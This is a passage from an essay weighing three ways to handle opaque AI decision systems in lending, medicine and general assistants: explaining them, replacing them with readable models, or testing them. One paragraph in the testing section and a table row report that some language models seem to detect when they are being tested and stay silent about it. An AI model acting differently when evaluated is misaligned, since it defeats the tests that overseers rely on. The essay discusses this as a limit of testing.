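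*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why such sets are often large for data about people. Whether a borrower repays may depend on whether she loses her job next year, which nobody can predict from her application. A complex model can fit chance events like this in its training data and then do worse on new cases. Analysts therefore limit themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about as well as the best one.

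The same argument implies that simple models should struggle where outcomes depend little on chance. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a complex network can keep learning finer patterns without mistaking random variation for a real pattern. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that this is why complex networks dominate in vision and language.

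Equally accurate models can rely on different facts. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled an outside agency's risk estimate in the FICO data, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18 per cent, but the two-layer additive model's rose by 1 per cent. The two models might also refuse different people. If each is wrong about 28 per cent of applicants, they could disagree about as many as 56 per cent. The lender's choice of model can therefore affect individual applicants even when it doesn't change overall accuracy.

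Liyanage and Thayasivam adjusted their income model to reduce the difference between its predictions for men and women. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, and accuracy barely changed. The model might still have been using other inputs as stand-ins for sex, but an auditor could look for them in its curves.

### The case against replacement

Readable models vary widely in how well they perform. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several with XGBoost on seven datasets, using a score where 1 is perfect. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three datasets, but on another it scored 0.358 to XGBoost's 0.974. A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on that dataset, so the cause of the low score was logistic regression's simple weighted sum rather than readability itself. But on a different dataset, the best readable model scored 0.878 to XGBoost's 0.942.

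Newer opaque models have also raised the standard. *TabAbax* (2026) reports that Kumo-Tabular, a neural network pretrained to work with tables, won about 95 per cent of its comparisons with 98 other methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. This is some evidence against Rudin's view that complex networks can't gain much on such data, but it doesn't show how large the gains are. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes how TabArena mainly uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often one model beats another. A model that is only slightly better everywhere can therefore have a very high rating, but a lender needs to know how many more good decisions it would make.

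Readable models also take work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 kinds on 216 datasets and found that those designed to be as compact as possible took much longer to train. Experts have to decide which facts to include and what counts as readable in their field. Companies have little reason to make the effort, since it is hard to charge for each use of a formula that anyone can copy.

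Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. She also proposes a milder rule, which would require companies selling a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule seems a good place to start, because it would show how much accuracy, if any, customers and the public gain from the opacity. But switching to a readable model doesn't explain decisions the black box has already made. If the lender replaces its network with a scorecard, the woman refused last March still won't learn why the network refused her.

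### Language models built to be read

Nobody knows how to build a conversational model as simple as a scorecard, so some researchers are instead training language models whose internal workings are easier to follow.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one idea over many neurons.

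They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention layer then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A different circuit, which decides how many brackets should close a list, averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in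 ordinary models of similar ability.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Making a model sparser worsened its predictions. Making it larger improved both its readability and its ability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives the same limit.

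A small circuit can also be misleading. The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* mostly reproduced the finding about size, then applied the same method to a nonsense task in which "is" had to follow a man's name and "when" a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet about 30 of its parts were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The method can therefore produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. This is a fault in how researchers extract circuits, and sparse models may still be easier to read than ordinary ones.

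Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found evidence that individual weights in sparse models can be interpreted. They had a language model write a short description of when each weight matters, then tested the description on new text. Descriptions held up reliably for about 15 and 10 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once, which produces neurons that mostly have a single meaning. The researchers offer the model for testing interpretability methods.

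A less drastic design loses much less performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model built by the company Guide Labs. Just before its output, the model passes its activations through a layer with about 33,000 named concepts and a remainder for whatever they don't cover. The score for each possible word is the exact sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder, as in an additive model. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

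However, the concept layer comes after the main network, so the sum shows which concepts favoured a word but not how the network decided that those concepts applied. It is also unclear how well people can use the concepts to correct the model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. At best, adjusting the concepts associated with danger made the model recognise 17 of the 85 emergencies it had missed, but also made it miss 25 of the 47 it had recognised. Adjusting random concepts worked about as well.

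Replacing an assistant that is already in use is a weak option. A hospital that relies on a commercial model can't retrain it, and no readable model has the same abilities. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing one, with translators between their activations. In an early test on a four-layer model, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the ordinary model chose. But this method still explains an unchanged model, and as with other such methods, the explanation may not be faithful.

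Leonelli accepts that a decision tree cannot replace a language model, and proposes using the language model for only part of the work. For a benefit claim, the language model would read the documents and extract facts such as income and residence. A Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts have approved, would then use those facts to assess the claim. The claimant could dispute a particular fact or probability. Leonelli regards extracting facts from text as an unsolved problem, and the language model could still misread a document. But an official can at least check the extracted facts against the documents.

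### Proof that it works

The other option is to accept opacity and ask for evidence of reliability, as in Chesterman's comparison with drugs that pass clinical trials. The philosopher Alex John London made a fuller version of this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. London therefore thought it more important to show that a medical AI system is accurate at a specific task than to explain how it works.

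In 2021, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar position, known as computational reliabilism. They argued that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it usually gives correct results. Evidence of this reliability can include formal checks, tests of robustness, expert knowledge and the system's track record. They added that even when an output is reliable, what the doctor ought to do also depends on the patient's values.

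Advocates of testing can also point to the poor record of explanations. Basu and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors, who warned that explanations in healthcare offer "false hope" because they don't reliably show when a model is wrong.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, want the law to put more weight on testing. They propose that independent bodies test high-risk systems before and after release, for fairness and legality as well as accuracy. They don't want testing to excuse opacity where an explanation is feasible, and they leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

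Tests are worst at detecting rare failures. If a system makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or about 3,000 failures in a million decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that in high-stakes decisions even one error may be too many. No method or human expert could meet that standard. But readable models have an advantage, because someone can see how a scorecard would treat an unusual applicant even if no such person appeared in the tests.

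Conditions can also change after the tests. Rudin describes a network that used the word "portable", printed on some X-rays, as a clue, though it reflected the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Such a network could do very well in tests at one hospital, then fail when that hospital bought new equipment. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company's secret model. The model rated the air as good when other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Testing at several sites and monitoring after release can catch many such faults, but sometimes only after they have done harm.

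Some language models seem to detect that they are being tested without mentioning it, which a drug in a trial can't do. Checking samples of ordinary use would help, but it might reveal that an assistant will do something dangerous only after it has done it. The lender's network is easier to test in this respect, because it will calculate the same score if the lender reruns a past application with the same 200 facts.

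The comparison with drugs fails most clearly when someone is owed reasons for a decision. A patient can hear about the risks and refuse the treatment, but a defendant can't refuse to be sentenced. Chesterman adds that courts are supposed to assess the individual case, not apply a forecast based on many other cases. Similarly, the law may entitle a refused loan applicant to reasons, and a lender's low error rate doesn't provide them.

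### Choosing a route

| Decision | Explain the model | Replace it | Test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a loan | can supply reasons for past refusals, which the lender must check | gives exact reasons, often with little loss of accuracy | measures errors and group differences, but gives no individual reasons |
| Looking for disease in a chest X-ray | can highlight a suspected false clue, but often misses unsuspected ones | difficult, because complex networks lead in vision | works well if doctors later confirm the diagnosis and several hospitals take part |
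| Answering varied requests as an assistant | provides leads for experiments, mixed with false details | no readable model has comparable abilities | covers only some uses, and the model may recognise a test |

For new loans, the lender should try a readable model first and keep the network only if it can show that the network performs meaningfully better. The lender still needs explanation tools for refusals the network has already made. It should test whichever model it uses, because even a readable scorecard can treat people badly.

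For X-rays, a hospital has better reason to rely on testing, because a more accurate opaque network may save lives. Explanation tools can help staff look for clues the network may be using, like the word "portable", but a convincing map from these tools shouldn't replace a trial at another hospital.

It makes more sense to judge each use of a general-purpose assistant separately. A company can test how well the assistant summarises contracts and have someone check the summaries. That evidence wouldn't justify letting the same assistant decide who loses their job.

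Sometimes it is best not to let a machine decide at all, which Chesterman includes among the possible responses to natural opacity. Criminal sentencing is a strong candidate, because the sentence needs a public justification and the defendant can't opt out. Human decisions are slower, though, and judges have biases that are harder to test for than a program's. Public rules can also replace a trained model without leaving the decision to one official's judgement. For example, a housing office could publish a points system that elected councillors have debated and approved. Families could then check their own scores, and voters could demand different rules.
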